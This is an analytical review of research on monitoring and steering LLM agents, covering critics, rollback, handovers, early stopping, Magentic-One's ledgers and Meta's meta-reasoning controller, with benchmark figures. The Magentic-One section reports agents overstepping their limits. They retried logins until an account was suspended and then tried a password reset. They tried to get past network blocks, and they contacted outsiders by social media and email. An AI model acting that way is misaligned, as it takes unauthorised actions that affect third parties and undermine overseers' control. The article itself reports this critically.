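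MiniMax did worse than GLM under supervision mostly because the two models react differently to interruptions. MiniMax got caught in a loop of interruptions and retries until it ran out of steps, and the share of HotPotQA tasks on which it gave no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%. Vasudev and colleagues partly blame the number of interventions, because rescaling the probabilities cut them to 0.73 per task for GLM but left MiniMax with 2.71. That number can't be the main cause, because with raw probabilities GLM received 2.50 interventions per task, almost as many as MiniMax, and with rollback it scored the same 70.3% as it did alone.

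The paper's counts of recoveries and disruptions don't help separate the causes. An appendix that pools HotPotQA and GAIA lists 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions for MiniMax, which would leave its success rate almost unchanged. Those counts can't explain a 26-point fall, so the success rates are better evidence.

Every HotPotQA task that the worker failed only under supervision was one it had answered correctly within its first two steps. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* is in *Scream 2*. The worker, Qwen3-8B, immediately identified Laurie Metcalf. The critic interrupted with a warning, so the worker ran a search, which set off another warning. This continued until the worker ran out of steps without submitting its answer.

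Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise against intervening in the first two steps. On HotPotQA, a stricter rule that allowed rollback only after step 5 brought Qwen3-8B to 53%, compared with 51% with the critic at its usual threshold. On ALFWorld, however, late intervention erased the gain. Qwen3-8B solved 4.3% of tasks with late rollback and 5.8% with late warnings, neither better than its result without intervention. Waiting protects a worker that tends to be right immediately, but may delay needed help for one that starts badly.

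### Would a better critic help?

The critic was less accurate in use than its AUROC of 0.94 implies, although the paper's title suggests that the critic was accurate and the interventions were at fault. In one set of 100 HotPotQA tasks, Qwen3-8B alone failed 42, but the supervisor used all three of its interventions on 78. At least 36 of those were tasks the worker had solved alone. AUROC measures only whether the critic ranks failing runs above successful ones, so many successful runs can still score above 0.6. Even with the interruptions, only 11 of the 58 tasks the worker had solved alone became failures.

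Raising the threshold should reduce false alarms, but no setting between 0.4 and 0.9 restored Qwen3-8B to the 57% success rate it had without the critic. The best setting, 0.7, reached 54%. The critic's usual threshold gave 51%, and interrupting at random equally often gave 49%, so the critic's skill made little difference to the damage on this benchmark.

Vasudev and colleagues also trained critics with 14 billion parameters, but none matched the small critic's AUROC of 0.936. The larger model reached 0.905 with the same training settings and 0.927 with the best of four configurations. They suspect that the training data, which came from just two benchmarks, was too narrow for size to help. They never used the larger critics to supervise a worker, so these results don't show what a frontier model would do in that role. Better evidence comes from Wen and colleagues' untrained frontier controllers,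 which mostly made their worker less accurate.

Vasudev and colleagues also calculated the most that any critic could gain from these interventions. They counted the results as if the supervisor had intervened only on runs that would otherwise fail, which sets *d* to zero and makes the gain *p·r*.

| HotPotQA | Alone | Rollback with perfect failure prediction | Better of two complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|
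| Qwen3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

Perfect prediction would add 4 to 8 points to the success rate, a useful but small gain, because rollback rarely turns a failure into a success. It rescued only about 18% of Qwen3-8B's failures and 11% of MiniMax's, since undoing a step doesn't tell the worker what to do differently.

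The last column shows the alternative of letting the worker finish two runs and keeping the better one. This gains 7 to 11 points in the table, although the paper's text gives 11 to 17. It can't disrupt a run because the choice comes after both are complete. It also recovers more failures, about 26% for Qwen3-8B, so this worker did better with a fresh start than with an interruption. However, these numbers assume that the better run is always chosen. When Vasudev and colleagues used the critic to choose between a successful and a failed run, it picked correctly on 7 of 11 tasks for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen3-8B. These are too few tasks to show whether the critic can tell the runs apart. Two runs also take about twice the computation, and the method doesn't suit tasks where each attempt has real effects, such as sending an email.

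A better message could raise the recovery rate. Vasudev and colleagues replaced the fixed warning with an explanation that the worker's own model wrote from the task and the flagged action. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its score without warnings, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The explanations were longer than the fixed warning but contained no new evidence, because the same model wrote them from the same transcript.

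Even a useful message has no effect if the model ignores it. *Precise but Uncoupled* (2026) compared two ways of connecting a reviewer to a model that solves mathematics problems. In a replication, 88% of the errors the reviewer flagged in the first arrangement were real, compared with 72% in the second. But the model used only 9% of the useful criticism in the first arrangement, compared with 74% in the second, where it also repaired more of its answers.

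### Calling a coach only under uncertainty

Vasudev and colleagues acknowledge that rollback and a stock warning are crude, so their results leave open whether a more selective or better-informed supervisor would do well. In *Player-Coach Teamwork* (2025), a worker called the Player acts in ALFWorld, and a second model, the Coach, steps in only when the Player is uncertain. The Coach may then clarify the goal or point out an observation the Player has overlooked. According to the companion paper, *Improving LLM Reasoning under Uncertainty with Coach-Player Multi-agent*, this feedback goes straight into the Player's context, and neither model needs extra training.

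The trigger combines two measures of uncertainty, normalised entropy and margin. Normalised entropy runs from 0, when the model puts all its probability on one option, to 1, when it spreads the probability evenly. The margin is the gap in probability between the two most likely options. If the Player gave two actions 50% each, the entropy would be 1 and the margin 0, which would be a strong reason to call the Coach. At 90% and 10%, the entropy would be about 0.47 and the margin 0.8.

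Both papers claim that the Coach raises the success rate on ALFWorld and shortens runs compared with agents that work alone, but their abstracts give no figures for either gain. Even a large gain would not fully answer Vasudev and colleagues, because their own crude supervisor did less harm on ALFWorld than on their other benchmarks. Tasks that the worker usually gets right would be a harder test. A trigger based on uncertainty could do well on them, since a worker that knows the answer at once would probably be confident and the Coach would not intervene. But the trigger would miss confident mistakes, like the wrong algorithm that Cognitive Demand Steering adopted while its estimate of uncertainty was close to zero.

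The Coach's advice is more promising than a warning of probable failure because it can point to an overlooked observation, which gives the Player something specific to act on. A warning alone does not. The observation must matter, though, and a Coach that sees only the Player's transcript can misread that transcript too.

Language models seem to need some such restraint when they decide when to help. *AI Assistants Overassist* (2026) compared them with people who watched a student work on brain teasers. The models stepped in earlier and more often. On six questions that the student would have solved alone, the models' intervention rate was 0.72 and the people's was 0.37. When the models received full information, their rate on those questions fell to zero, while the people's was 0.40. A supervisor in the middle of a real task usually lacks that information.

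*AgentTether* (2026) instead builds the restraint into the controller, which requires direct evidence before it intervenes, such as a repeated call or an unexpected destructive action. The controller averages recent scores so that a single exploratory step can't trigger an intervention. It also spaces interventions apart, avoids repeating the same reminder and picks the least disruptive response available. These limits are meant to prevent the kind of loop MiniMax got stuck in, where each interruption led to another.

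### Predicting whether help will help

A selective trigger can still fire at the wrong moments. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two runs that each have an 82% risk of failure. In one, a stronger model could still finish the task if it took over. In the other, the task can no longer be completed, and the best choice is to quit. A controller that uses only the risk must treat both runs the same way, so it will get at least one of them wrong. A measure of uncertainty has the same weakness, because it reflects how likely the worker is to succeed, not what an intervention would change.

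Recalibrating the risk scores doesn't solve this. If two runs both have a predicted risk of 82%, recalibration may change both to 75%, but they keep the same place in the ranking. Zhang and colleagues cut the average calibration error of one confidence score from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on that score did not improve.

Zhang and colleagues trained their controller on the results of intervening. Ordinary logs record only what happened after the option actually taken, so the team replayed ALFWorld runs to a chosen point and tried every option from there: letting the worker continue, handing the task over, or quitting. They then trained a simple statistical model on 26 features of the run so far, such as the step number and the type of the latest action. Once trained, the controller makes a single choice from those features without needing trial runs.

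One experiment tested how much the training target mattered by changing only the label and keeping the features, model and decision procedure the same. Regret, the average shortfall from the best available option, was 0.513 when the model learned to predict failure and 0.094 when it learned to predict the value of handing over. Among the points with a predicted failure risk above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting was best in 48%, so a high predicted risk was almost no help in choosing between the two.

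In that comparison, ALFWorld's built-in planner took over the task, but few real deployments have an expert planner like it. Zhang and colleagues then replaced the planner with GPT-5.4 in a live test on 300 new tasks. The workers were two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

| Controller | Success | Tasks handed over | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0% | −0.72 |
| Always hands over | 40% | 100% | −0.39 |
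| Uses predicted failure | 37% | 48% | −0.15 |
| Uses predicted benefit | 45% | 35% | +0.02 |

The controller trained on benefit succeeded more often than the one trained on failure, with fewer handovers. It also had a higher success rate than handing over every task, presumably because it let the small worker finish some tasks that GPT-5.4 would have failed.

The average score counts a success as 1, a failure as −1 and quitting as 0, with small deductions for each step and handover. Quitting every task after one step would score −0.01, only slightly below the best controller and far above the controller that used predicted failure. The best controller quit 28% of the tasks, and Zhang and colleagues note that they can't tell how much of its advantage comes from better handovers and how much from quitting at the right times.

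Using predicted failure as the trigger still raised the success rate here from 24% to 37%. On the same benchmark, Vasudev and colleagues' supervisors gained at most 4.7 points in the pilot and 2.8 in the full run. The two teams used different workers and settings, but the obvious difference is that a much stronger model finished the job in the first case, while in Vasudev and colleagues' tests the same worker carried on after a vague warning or an undone step.

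Zhang and colleagues' other results fit this explanation. On HotpotQA and a set of school mathematics problems, the controller could only have the same worker check its answer. The better controller cut regret by just 0.019 and 0.029 respectively, and the HotpotQA figure is within the error margin. In a small ALFWorld trial, having the same model repair its own run beat letting it continue in at most one case out of eight. These experiments largely answer Vasudev and colleagues' objection when a supervisor can call on a stronger model, but they support it when the supervisor can only have the worker redo or check its own work.

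Collecting the training data roughly doubles the computation because each run needs an extra branch. In one test, a quarter of the extra branches kept 92% of the benefit. The developer also needs an environment that can be rewound, such as a simulated kitchen, which rules out live customer accounts.

### Handing over to a person

A monitor can pass the task to a person instead of a stronger model. *Agentic Metacognition* (Xu, 2025) describes a rule-based monitor that watches an agent built on a low-code platform, where users assemble software with little programming. The monitor predicts failure if the agent repeats the same call about three times, a step takes unusually long, or the task seems too complex or too important for the agent. It then passes the task to a person, with the conversation so far, any partial results, and a summary of what the agent was trying to do and why it stopped.

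Xu reports a success rate of 83.56% with the monitor (517 runs) and 75.78% without it (512 runs). But the monitor handed over only three tasks, and only one of those succeeded. At the unmonitored rate, 517 runs would produce about 392 successes, but the monitored agent had 432. Handovers account for only one of the 40 extra successes. The difference is unlikely to be chance, so the two sets of runs probably differed in some way unrelated to handovers.

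The average run took 10 millionths of a second without the monitor and about 123 millionths with it. A call to a language model takes far longer than either, so these runs can't have included one, let alone a person finishing a task. The experiment also covered only one predefined type of failure. It demonstrates the handover procedure but doesn't answer Vasudev and colleagues.

The idea could still work, because a person often has knowledge or permissions that the agent lacks, which should raise the recovery rate. Disruptions should also be rare if the person can see that the agent was doing fine and let it continue. A false alarm would then mainly take up the person's time, which the success formula leaves out. With Vasudev and colleagues' critic, which raised three alarms on 78 of 100 tasks, people would soon stop reading the summaries. Zhang and colleagues' score includes a deduction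 for each handover, which a developer could set to reflect the minutes a person spends.

### Stopping early to save money

Some supervisors stop a failing run instead of trying to rescue it. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn then Bet*, built a monitor at Amazon that learns simple rules for recognising a hopeless run. A rule might fire when the worker repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails. As in SOMA, the decision depends on more than one reading. The monitor multiplies a running score by a number above 1 each time a rule fires and by a number below 1 each time none does, and it stops the run when the score reaches a set limit. Chen and colleagues can prove a bound on how often the monitor stops a run that would have succeeded, under assumptions that are mainly about future runs resembling the recorded ones.

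In a test on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, with the small model Ministral 3 8B as the worker, the monitor saved 34% of the tokens. The share of finished runs that were correct rose from 18.3% to 21.6%, but the number of solved bugs could only fall, because stopping a run can't recover it (*r* is zero). The false-alarm rate was 13.6%. These percentages are consistent with 120 runs, 22 of which would have succeeded without the monitor. If so, the monitor stopped 32 runs, including three of those 22, and 19 of the remaining 88 were correct.

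Stopping runs early saved tokens but lost three successes, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how the harness uses the saved tokens. The monitor stopped 32 runs, so if the harness restarted each one from scratch, about one in ten restarts would have to succeed to make up for the loss.

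## Magentic-One: an orchestrator that records progress and replans

Stopping a failing run saves money, but the task stays unsolved unless the system then tries something different. Magentic-One, which Microsoft Research released in November 2024, records what one attempt has established before it starts the next. *Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a lead model, the orchestrator, that directs four specialists. WebSurfer operates a browser, FileSurfer reads documents, Coder writes programs and ComputerTerminal runs them. ComputerTerminal is ordinary software, while the orchestrator and the other three specialists ran on GPT-4o in the standard version.

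The orchestrator both monitors and controls the specialists. Each specialist acts only when the orchestrator calls it, and works from an instruction the orchestrator wrote. SOMA and MetaCtrl instead interrupt a worker that would otherwise continue on its own.

### Two ledgers and two loops

The outer loop maintains the task ledger. Before any specialist acts, the orchestrator fills this ledger with facts it has been given or has verified, facts to look up, facts to work out, and educated guesses. Listing guesses separately lets the orchestrator use what the model remembers from training without treating it as established. The orchestrator then writes a plan in ordinary language that assigns each step to a specialist, though agents don't have to follow the plan exactly. The ledger is a shared written record like the blackboard in Hearsay-II, but only the orchestrator writes in it.

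The inner loop produces the progress ledger. At each step, the orchestrator reads the task ledger and the conversation so far, and answers five questions:

- Is the task complete?
- Are the agents repeating themselves?
- Are they making progress?
- Which agent should act next?
- What should that agent do?

The chosen agent carries out the instruction and reports back, and the orchestrator answers the questions again.

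A stall counter goes up by one whenever the orchestrator reports repetition or a lack of progress. Fourney and colleagues set the limit at two, so the third stalled step ends the inner loop. The orchestrator then considers what went wrong, what it has learned and what to do differently. It updates the task ledger, revises the plan, clears every agent's context and restarts the inner loop. The run ends when the orchestrator judges the task complete or reaches a limit on time or attempts. It then reviews the transcript and gives an answer or its best guess.

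Like the threshold in SOMA, the counter prevents a single bad step from triggering the drastic intervention. Clearing the contexts also removes the failed attempts from the specialists' input, where they might have led the specialists to repeat the same approach.

### A stall and a replan

Suppose a user asks how many more passengers an island ferry carried in 2019 than in 2009. WebSurfer finds a table on the ferry operator's website that gives 412,000 passengers for 2019 but begins in 2015. It spends the next three steps looking for the 2009 figure on the same site. One page it opens shows that the company took over the route in 2012. The orchestrator marks all three steps as stalled, and the third triggers a replan.

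| | At the third stall | One step after the replan |
|---|---|---|
| Task ledger: facts | The user wants the 2019 figure minus the 2009 figure | Also: 412,000 passengers in 2019; the operator took over in 2012; its site has no figure for 2009 |
| Task ledger: to look up | Passengers in 2009 and 2019 | Passengers in 2009 |
| Task ledger: to work out | The difference | The difference |
| Task ledger: guesses | The operator publishes figures for every year | The port authority's 2009 report has the figure |
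| Task ledger: plan | WebSurfer finds both figures on the operator's site | WebSurfer finds the port authority's report and FileSurfer reads it |
| Progress ledger: complete? | No | No |
| Progress ledger: repeating? | Yes | No |
| Progress ledger: progress? | No | Yes |
| Progress ledger: next agent | WebSurfer | FileSurfer |
| Progress ledger: instruction | Search the site again for 2009 (never sent) | Find the passenger total in the report |
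| Stall counter | 3 | 0 |

FileSurfer finds a total of 365,000, and the orchestrator answers 47,000.

The replan worked because the transcript contained the takeover date, which the first plan had not used. Vasudev and colleagues' rollback undid a step but gave the worker no new information. The orchestrator can do better only when the failed attempt has turned up something useful or the model can propose another place to look.

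### What the ledgers were worth in 2024

Fourney and colleagues tested Magentic-One on GAIA, AssistantBench and WebArena between August and October 2024. AssistantBench has time-consuming questions about real websites, and WebArena has tasks on imitation sites such as a shop and a forum. A second version of Magentic-One used o1-preview, an early reasoning model, for the outer loop and the Coder.

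| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o and o1-preview | Best rival at the time | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 32.3% | 38.0% | 40.5% | 92.0% |
| AssistantBench (partial credit) | 25.3% | 27.7% | 26.4% | – |
| WebArena | 32.8% | – | 57.1% | 78.2% |

The version of Magentic-One that used o1-preview did not differ significantly from the best systems on GAIA and AssistantBench. It has no WebArena score because o1-preview refused many of the tasks, including 26% of those on a site for managing code. The same configuration worked across three benchmarks, which was unusual then, but a task required dozens of model calls and could take tens of minutes and cost several US dollars.

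Fourney and colleagues suggest that the orchestrator's overhead is worthwhile on long tasks but creates extra chances for error on short ones. Their AssistantBench results fit this, but their GAIA results don't. The o1-preview version scored higher than the best competing system on GAIA's easiest level, by 54.8% to 53.8%, but lower on the two harder levels.

To test the ledgers, Fourney and colleagues replaced the orchestrator with a simple one that only chose which agent acted next. Performance on GAIA's validation questions fell by 31%. This must be a relative fall, since the full system solved only about a third of GAIA's test questions, so the simple version lost about three in every ten correct answers. Removing specialist agents reduced performance by similar amounts, from 21% without the Coder and ComputerTerminal to 39% without FileSurfer.

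The simple orchestrator also had no plan, no loop detection and no way to give explicit instructions. The experiment therefore supports the combination of these features but doesn't show how much the written records contributed. Telling WebSurfer what to search for might account for much of the difference. The experiment also doesn't compare Magentic-One with a single agent that has all the same tools.

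### What a self-reported ledger can miss

In the ferry example, suppose the port authority's total of 365,000 covers every ferry that uses the port. FileSurfer reports the number correctly, but the orchestrator marks the task complete with a wrong answer. All five answers in the progress ledger come from one model's reading of the conversation, so the ledger has no independent evidence that could expose the mistake. If the orchestrator replanned at that point instead, it might list the 365,000 as a verified fact. The specialists would then start again with the number but without the page that showed what it counted.

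The stall counter depends on the same judgement. If WebSurfer keeps rewording a hopeless search, the orchestrator may count each attempt as progress, and the counter would not increase. A program that counts repeated error messages or visits to the same page would catch some of these cases.

In Magentic-One's failure analysis, GPT-4o wrote a post-mortem of each run from its logs, then sorted the causes into categories. The most common category was persisting with actions that weren't working, such as repeating a failed search unchanged, even though the orchestrator checks for repetition at every step. In one example, the orchestrator itself kept directing agents to try the same flawed approach. The next most common was declaring a task complete without checking the result.

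These categories are a rough guide, because a language model produced them and some of the examples are doubtful. One example describes two agents looking up order histories at once, although the orchestrator calls one agent at a time.

The agents also took steps that nobody had authorised. During development, a configuration error stopped them from logging in to a test website. They kept trying until the site temporarily suspended the account, and then tried to reset its password. Other agents identified WebArena's Reddit as an imitation and tried to visit the real site, but network restrictions blocked them. In a handful of cases, agents tried to ask people for help by posting on social media, emailing textbook authors and, once, drafting a freedom of information request. These attempts failed because the agents lacked the necessary tools or accounts, or because human observers stopped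 them.

None of the five questions covers whether a step is permitted or reversible. This is a serious omission because the system looks for another approach when one fails. If a login fails, for example, it could try resetting the password. Fourney and colleagues recommend giving agents as few permissions as possible and having them check with a person before any costly or irreversible action.

### The design in Microsoft's current software

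Magentic-One ran on AutoGen, Microsoft's open-source library for building agents. Magentic-One's orchestration method, now called Magentic orchestration, is part of a newer toolkit, Agent Framework. Microsoft's *Agent Framework's Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) announced in July that the method was stable in Python and .NET. A manager still plans, checks a progress ledger each round and replans after a stall, but developers supply their own specialist agents. The sample code allows ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. The original team of agents remains an experimental project, according to Microsoft's *Magentic-One* page.

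The standard manager uses the prompts from the 2024 paper. Developers can have a person approve or revise the plan before work starts and again after a stall, and that person might spot a bad guess in the ledger. Microsoft's documentation warns that nobody has tested how well the method performs outside the original design. A training module, *Use Magentic orchestration*, advises against the method when the steps are known in advance, when speed matters most, or when the developer expects frequent stalls with no clear way out.

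### Orchestration against a single agent

The 2024 ablation did not settle whether one capable agent would do as well. Several experiments in 2026 tested this with designs related to Magentic-One, and their results depend heavily on the model. In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on 1,514 questions about messy collections of files, databases and web pages. Their orchestrated version had a planner, specialists and a verifier that accepted each result or sent it back, but no ledgers or stall counter.

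| How the model behaves alone | Models | Change in accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Often answers without looking at the data | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 | +22.8 points | 4.0 times |
| Looks, but often gives up | Gemini 2.5 Flash, GLM-4.7-Flash | +1.8 points | 2.3 times |
| Investigates thoroughly | Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | −5.0 points | 1.7 times |

Orchestration helped most when it corrected a specific bad habit. Alone, GPT-5.5 scored 21% and Gemini 25%, but orchestration raised GPT-5.5's score by 35 points and Gemini's by less than one. The extra computation doesn't explain most of GPT-5.5's gain. When Sourati and colleagues made a single GPT-5.5 agent use a tool before answering, or make as many calls as the orchestrated version, it closed at most 37% of the gap between the two versions.

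For the three strongest models, the verifier approved 87% of the wrong answers. It could also be too strict. GPT-6 Astra, working alone, took four calls to find out whether any metropolitan area had more reports of identity theft than of fraud. Under orchestration, the verifier rejected a table labelled "Fraud and Other", and after 41 calls the system reported that the question could not be settled.

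Sourati and colleagues also measured the share of expected steps that each run completed. Orchestration raised this share by 11 points for the strongest models, but their accuracy fell by 5 points. A progress ledger tracks something similar, so a supervisor could record steady progress even when the run is heading towards a worse answer.

Other experiments found that the benefit shrinks as models improve. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) compared a single agent with a planner-executor pair on business software. The pair helped weaker models modestly, by at most 6.8 points (with Claude Sonnet 4.6), and the single agent was consistently cheaper. The paper concludes that orchestration mainly compensates for a model's difficulty with complex tasks.

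The advantage of using several agents instead of one also depends on the size of the context window. In a simulation, *OrchBench* (2026) found that the average quality advantage shrank from 0.302 with a limit of 16,000 tokens to 0.007 with 128,000. A single agent with a small window has to compress its notes repeatedly and loses information each time. With the larger window, several agents still had an advantage only on the longest problems.

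Adding recovery steps doesn't reliably help either. On 53 of GAIA's easiest tasks, *ChromaFlow* (2026) solved 29 with its basic configuration and 27 with extra recovery orchestration, while the estimated cost rose from $197 to $232. The two-task difference could easily be chance.

*Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (Santos, 2026) is a pilot and the closest test of Magentic-One's own design. It used both ledgers to work out the value-added tax on 40 invented cross-border sales, with five runs of each. The orchestrator got 72% right with one worker, 83% with two or three, and 77% with five. A single agent with no ledgers and a matching token budget scored 6.5 points below the two-worker version, but the difference was within the margin of error.

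Santos's orchestrator was ordinary code that followed a fixed order of subtasks, checked each record and retried failures. The pilot tests record-keeping and retries, but not replanning or a model's judgement of its own progress. One planted record that was false but correctly formatted passed the checks and lowered accuracy in every configuration. Accuracy fell most when the work was split among the most workers, probably because each saw less of the original case and relied more on the records.

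## Meta's agent that separates control from task work

Magentic-One's orchestrator chooses the next step by answering five questions about the conversation so far. The Meta-Reasoning Agent, which Meta Superintelligence Labs presented in September 2026, uses at least four model calls to make the same choice. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin et al., 2026) argues that directing a long run is hard enough to need its own reasoning process, in which the model can look up earlier results before deciding. After a bad decision, the agent may use its remaining calls on an approach that has already failed, or discard a correct answer.

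Each call used for direction leaves one fewer for the task, so the design is worthwhile only if four calls of deliberation lead to more progress than four more calls of ordinary work.

### Workers, artifacts and a short account of the run

Workers do the task and a controller directs them. Dahal and colleagues use "controller" for the whole supervisor, including the part that monitors. On reasoning problems, a worker is a single model call that returns text. On programming tasks, it is a coding agent that runs commands, edits files and makes many model calls before it reports back. Unlike Magentic-One's WebSurfer and Coder, the workers have no fixed roles. The controller instructs each worker to make a fresh attempt, check an argument or repair an earlier draft.

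The harness stores each worker's output as an "artifact" with an identifier and a title. The controller can store its own notes in the same place. The harness normally shows it only the titles of older entries, and it has to request the full text to reread one.

Between decisions, the controller keeps only a short written account of the run, which it rewrites each time. On programming tasks, the account lists which features work, which are broken, which a worker claims to have built but nobody has checked, and which nobody has attempted, along with the approaches that failed. Each entry must cite a worker's report or a saved version of the code, and under the prompt's rules a claim counts as fact only if a saved version or a test supports it. This rule is stricter than any in Magentic-One's task ledger, but the model that writes the account still decides whether the evidence is good enough.

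### One unverified lemma, stage by stage

Dahal and colleagues illustrate the process with a proof whose main argument looks sound but depends on a central lemma, or intermediate result, that is still unverified. The budget and exact assignments below are illustrative. Suppose one worker has written the proof, another has returned a critique pointing to the lemma, and 40 of the run's 100 calls remain.

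The cycle begins with *assess*, which receives the full new outputs and the previous account. It gives each candidate solution one of three verdicts: likely correct, has gaps, or fundamentally flawed. Here it marks the proof as having gaps and rewrites the account to record that the main argument looks promising and the lemma is still open.

*Propose* lists what the controller could do next. It could have a worker try to prove the lemma, have another check the main argument, or abandon the approach. This stage doesn't receive the remaining budget, so it has no reason to leave out a good option that would use too much of it.

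*Evaluate* does receive the budget, and compares what each option would probably add with the calls it would use. It makes this comparison in words, where the value-of-computation rule uses numbers. The proof depends on the lemma, so *evaluate* assigns two workers to settle it before using calls on another full attempt.

*Dispatch* sends each worker an instruction and a selection of stored outputs. One worker receives the proof and the critique, with an instruction to prove the lemma from the assumptions stated in the proof. The other receives no stored outputs, so that the existing argument can't bias it. Its instruction contains the lemma and a request for a counterexample. Both workers see the original problem, but neither sees the controller's account or its deliberation, so each instruction has to make sense alone. According to the prompt for programming tasks, the biggest failure at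 this stage is sending a worker only the short label of an action.

If the second worker finds a counterexample, the next cycle can record the approach as a dead end. If the first worker proves the lemma, the controller still can't finish, because it can submit only a stored output and can't write an answer itself. It has to assign a third worker to combine the two pieces, then go through the stages again before it stops. This takes at least 15 calls, 12 for control and 3 for workers. A controller that made each decision in one call would need 6.

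The harness records which stored outputs each worker received. Dahal and colleagues draw this record as an artifact graph, with an arrow from each output a worker was given to the output it produced. In the example, an arrow leads from the original proof to the proof of the lemma, and arrows lead from both to the combined version. The search for a counterexample has no arrows, because that worker started from nothing. The graph shows whether a run built on its earlier work or kept starting again, but not whether a worker used what it was given. On programming tasks, it also misses anything that workers pass on through shared files.

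### The comparison with direct control

Dahal and colleagues built a simpler controller, the Direct Control Agent, to test whether the elaborate one helps. Both use the same underlying model, workers and call limit, and both write the workers' instructions and choose which earlier outputs the workers receive. But the Direct Control Agent makes each decision in a single call, within one conversation that accumulates everything the workers have returned.

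Both agents ran on four benchmarks:

- IMO ProofBench-Advanced has 30 hard mathematical proofs, each graded 0, 1, 6 or 7.
- ARC-AGI-2 has 120 puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that links them and applies it to a new grid.
- LongCoT-mini has 507 problems in logic, computer science, chemistry, chess and mathematics. The individual steps are manageable, but one slip along the way spoils the answer.
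- ProgramBench has 200 programs to rebuild from scratch.

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) is the closest of the four to the long jobs Meta's design is meant for. It gives an agent a working program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. The agent can run the program any number of times and must write new code that behaves the same way. The programs range from small command-line tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. Hidden tests, typically 770 per program, compare the copy with the original.

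The table shows the score with direct control and then with meta-reasoning, both at the study's largest allowance of 1,200 calls on ProgramBench and 100 on the others.

| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMO ProofBench-Advanced | 82.7% → 91.3% | 93.3% → 94.6% | 78.0% → 80.2% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 77.5% → 84.2% | 75.8% → 79.2% | 77.5% → 80.0% |
| LongCoT-mini | 53.5% → 62.7% | 64.7% → 65.1% | 65.3% → 66.5% |
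| ProgramBench | 46.9% → 48.7% | 63.7% → 71.5% | 65.3% → 67.2% |

Meta-reasoning scored higher in all 12 comparisons. If the two controllers were equally good and the comparisons independent, that would happen about once in 4,000 times. The comparisons aren't fully independent, since the three models attempted the same problems, but luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

It could still explain several of the individual gains. The ARC-AGI-2 gains are eight, four and three puzzles out of 120, and GPT-5.5's gain on LongCoT-mini is two problems out of 507. On the proofs, GPT-5.5 gained less than half the marks available for a single problem. Gemini's gains on the proofs and LongCoT-mini and GPT-5.5's gain on ProgramBench are the three largest, and together they account for more than half of the total.

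With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, meta-reasoning also beat Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, by 71.5% to 58.0%. Direct control accounts for 5.7 points of that 13.5-point lead, so a good part of the lead comes from handing work to a series of fresh workers, which both methods do. Dahal and colleagues also switched off Codex's built-in tools and gave it the same command line that their workers used. This makes the comparison more even, but Codex might score differently as customers use it. With Opus 4.8, Anthropic's Claude Code scored 65.5%, about the same as direct control and 1.7 points below meta-reasoning.

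A score of 71.5% is the average share of hidden tests passed, not the share of programs that work. Yang and colleagues' main measure is the share of programs that pass every test. In their own experiments, published in May 2026, none of the nine models fully rebuilt any program. They warn that one failed test can reveal a fundamental flaw, and that the pass rate is useful only for comparing systems. Dahal and colleagues use it that way, so their ranking is still valid, but a gain of 7.8 points may not have produced any more usable programs.

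### Equal allowances, unequal spending

The two agents had the same call limit but used different amounts of it. With GPT-5.5 on ProgramBench, direct control stopped after about 18% of its 1,200 calls, or roughly 216. Meta-reasoning used between 89% and 101% across the three models, going slightly over when the harness let workers finish what they had started. The GPT-5.5 comparison is therefore between direct control and a meta-reasoning agent that made about five times as many calls.

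| ProgramBench | Allowance of 400 calls | Allowance of 1,200 calls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, direct control | about 64% | 63.7% |
| GPT-5.5, meta-reasoning | 64.1% | 71.5% |
| Opus 4.8, direct control | 62.7% | 65.3% |
| Opus 4.8, meta-reasoning | 56.6% | 67.2% |

At an allowance of 400 calls, GPT-5.5 scored about the same with either controller, so the better controller's whole advantage came from the next 800 calls. Finding useful work for those calls is an achievement, and it matters to users who want the best possible program and can wait for it. But the advantage may come more from persistence than from careful deliberation.

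The prompts support that suspicion. The staged controller may stop a programming run only when its lists of broken, unchecked and unattempted features are empty or contain nothing worth pursuing. While budget remains, it must consider whether one more assignment would "add more than nothing" and continue if so. The direct controller must also ensure that the copy reproduces every feature, but its stopping instruction is just to finish when the implementation is ready. Adding a few sentences to that prompt might have closed part of the gap.

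GPT models also seem especially likely to stop early. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.4 made an average of 16 calls per program, compared with 93 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 260 for Opus 4.6. Sourati and colleagues observed a similar tendency in GPT-5.5, and Meta's controller may be correcting it.

A fairer test of deliberation would give direct control the same number of calls. Five separate direct-control runs of about 216 calls each would use roughly as many calls as one run with meta-reasoning, and the agent could submit the best of the five. As with Vasudev and colleagues' paired runs, this would require a way to identify the best one. That is easier than usual on ProgramBench, because an agent can run each copy beside the original and compare their behaviour.

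Opus 4.8 provides better evidence that persistence alone doesn't determine the score. With direct control, it made about twice as many calls as the allowance grew, from 376 to 768, but its score rose by only 2.6 points and peaked at the middle allowance of 800. Over the same range, its score with meta-reasoning rose by 10.6 points. But meta-reasoning started 6.1 points behind direct control and finished only 1.9 points ahead, and its lead over direct control's best score was even smaller.

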